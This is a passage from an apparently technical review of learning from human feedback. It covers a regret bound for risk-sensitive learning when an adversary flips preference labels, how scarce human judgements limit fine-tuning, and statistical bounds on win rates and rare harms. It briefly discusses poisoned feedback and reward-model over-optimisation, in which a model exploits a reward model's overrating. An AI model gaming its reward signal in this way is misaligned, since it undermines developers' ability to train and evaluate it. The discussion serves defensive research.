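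Risk aversion also makes wrong labels more harmful. Ni and Lai (2026), in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, study an agent that maximises the CVaR of its return while an adversary reverses up to $F$ of its $K$ comparisons. Their algorithm gives less weight to comparisons about poorly understood features, where a false label would do the most damage. For linear rewards and a known environment, they prove that the total regret is at most on the order of

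$$\frac{d}{m}\sqrt{\frac{K}{\tau}} + \frac{dF}{m\tau}$$

where $d$ is now the number of features, $\tau$ is the CVaR level and $m$ measures how strongly preferences respond to reward differences. Moving from the mean to the worst 5% multiplies the first term by 4.5 and the second, which comes from the false labels, by 20. If a fixed share of the labels is false, the second term grows as fast as $K$, so the bound on the average regret never reaches zero.

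The weighting reduced regret under all four kinds of attack in the experiments. But the agent collects new data and is optimistic under uncertainty, so the theorem does not cover a cautious learner with a fixed set of comparisons.

### Scarce judgements

The comparison with offline learning is imperfect because most fine-tuning methods can generate as many new answers as they need. The developer also knows the starting model's probabilities exactly and doesn't need to estimate the baseline. The scarce data are human judgements of the answers.

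This makes some of the earlier problems easier to solve. If the new model produces answers that the reward model overrates, people can compare some of those answers and the developer can retrain the reward model on the results, much as an online learner corrects its overestimates. Huang and colleagues note that such feedback reduces over-optimisation but is expensive, and impractical in many settings.

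A developer can also compare the new model with the old one before release, without importance weights. If people prefer the new model's answer for 560 of 1,000 new prompts, a one-sided 95% lower bound on its win rate is about 53%. Rare harm is much harder to rule out. Even if none of the 1,000 answers is harmful, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3%, or 3,000 harmful answers in a million.

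These advantages are smaller for a language model that acts as an agent, since its actions can have real consequences before anyone judges them. Aouad and colleagues expect over-optimisation to become more serious as agents run for longer.
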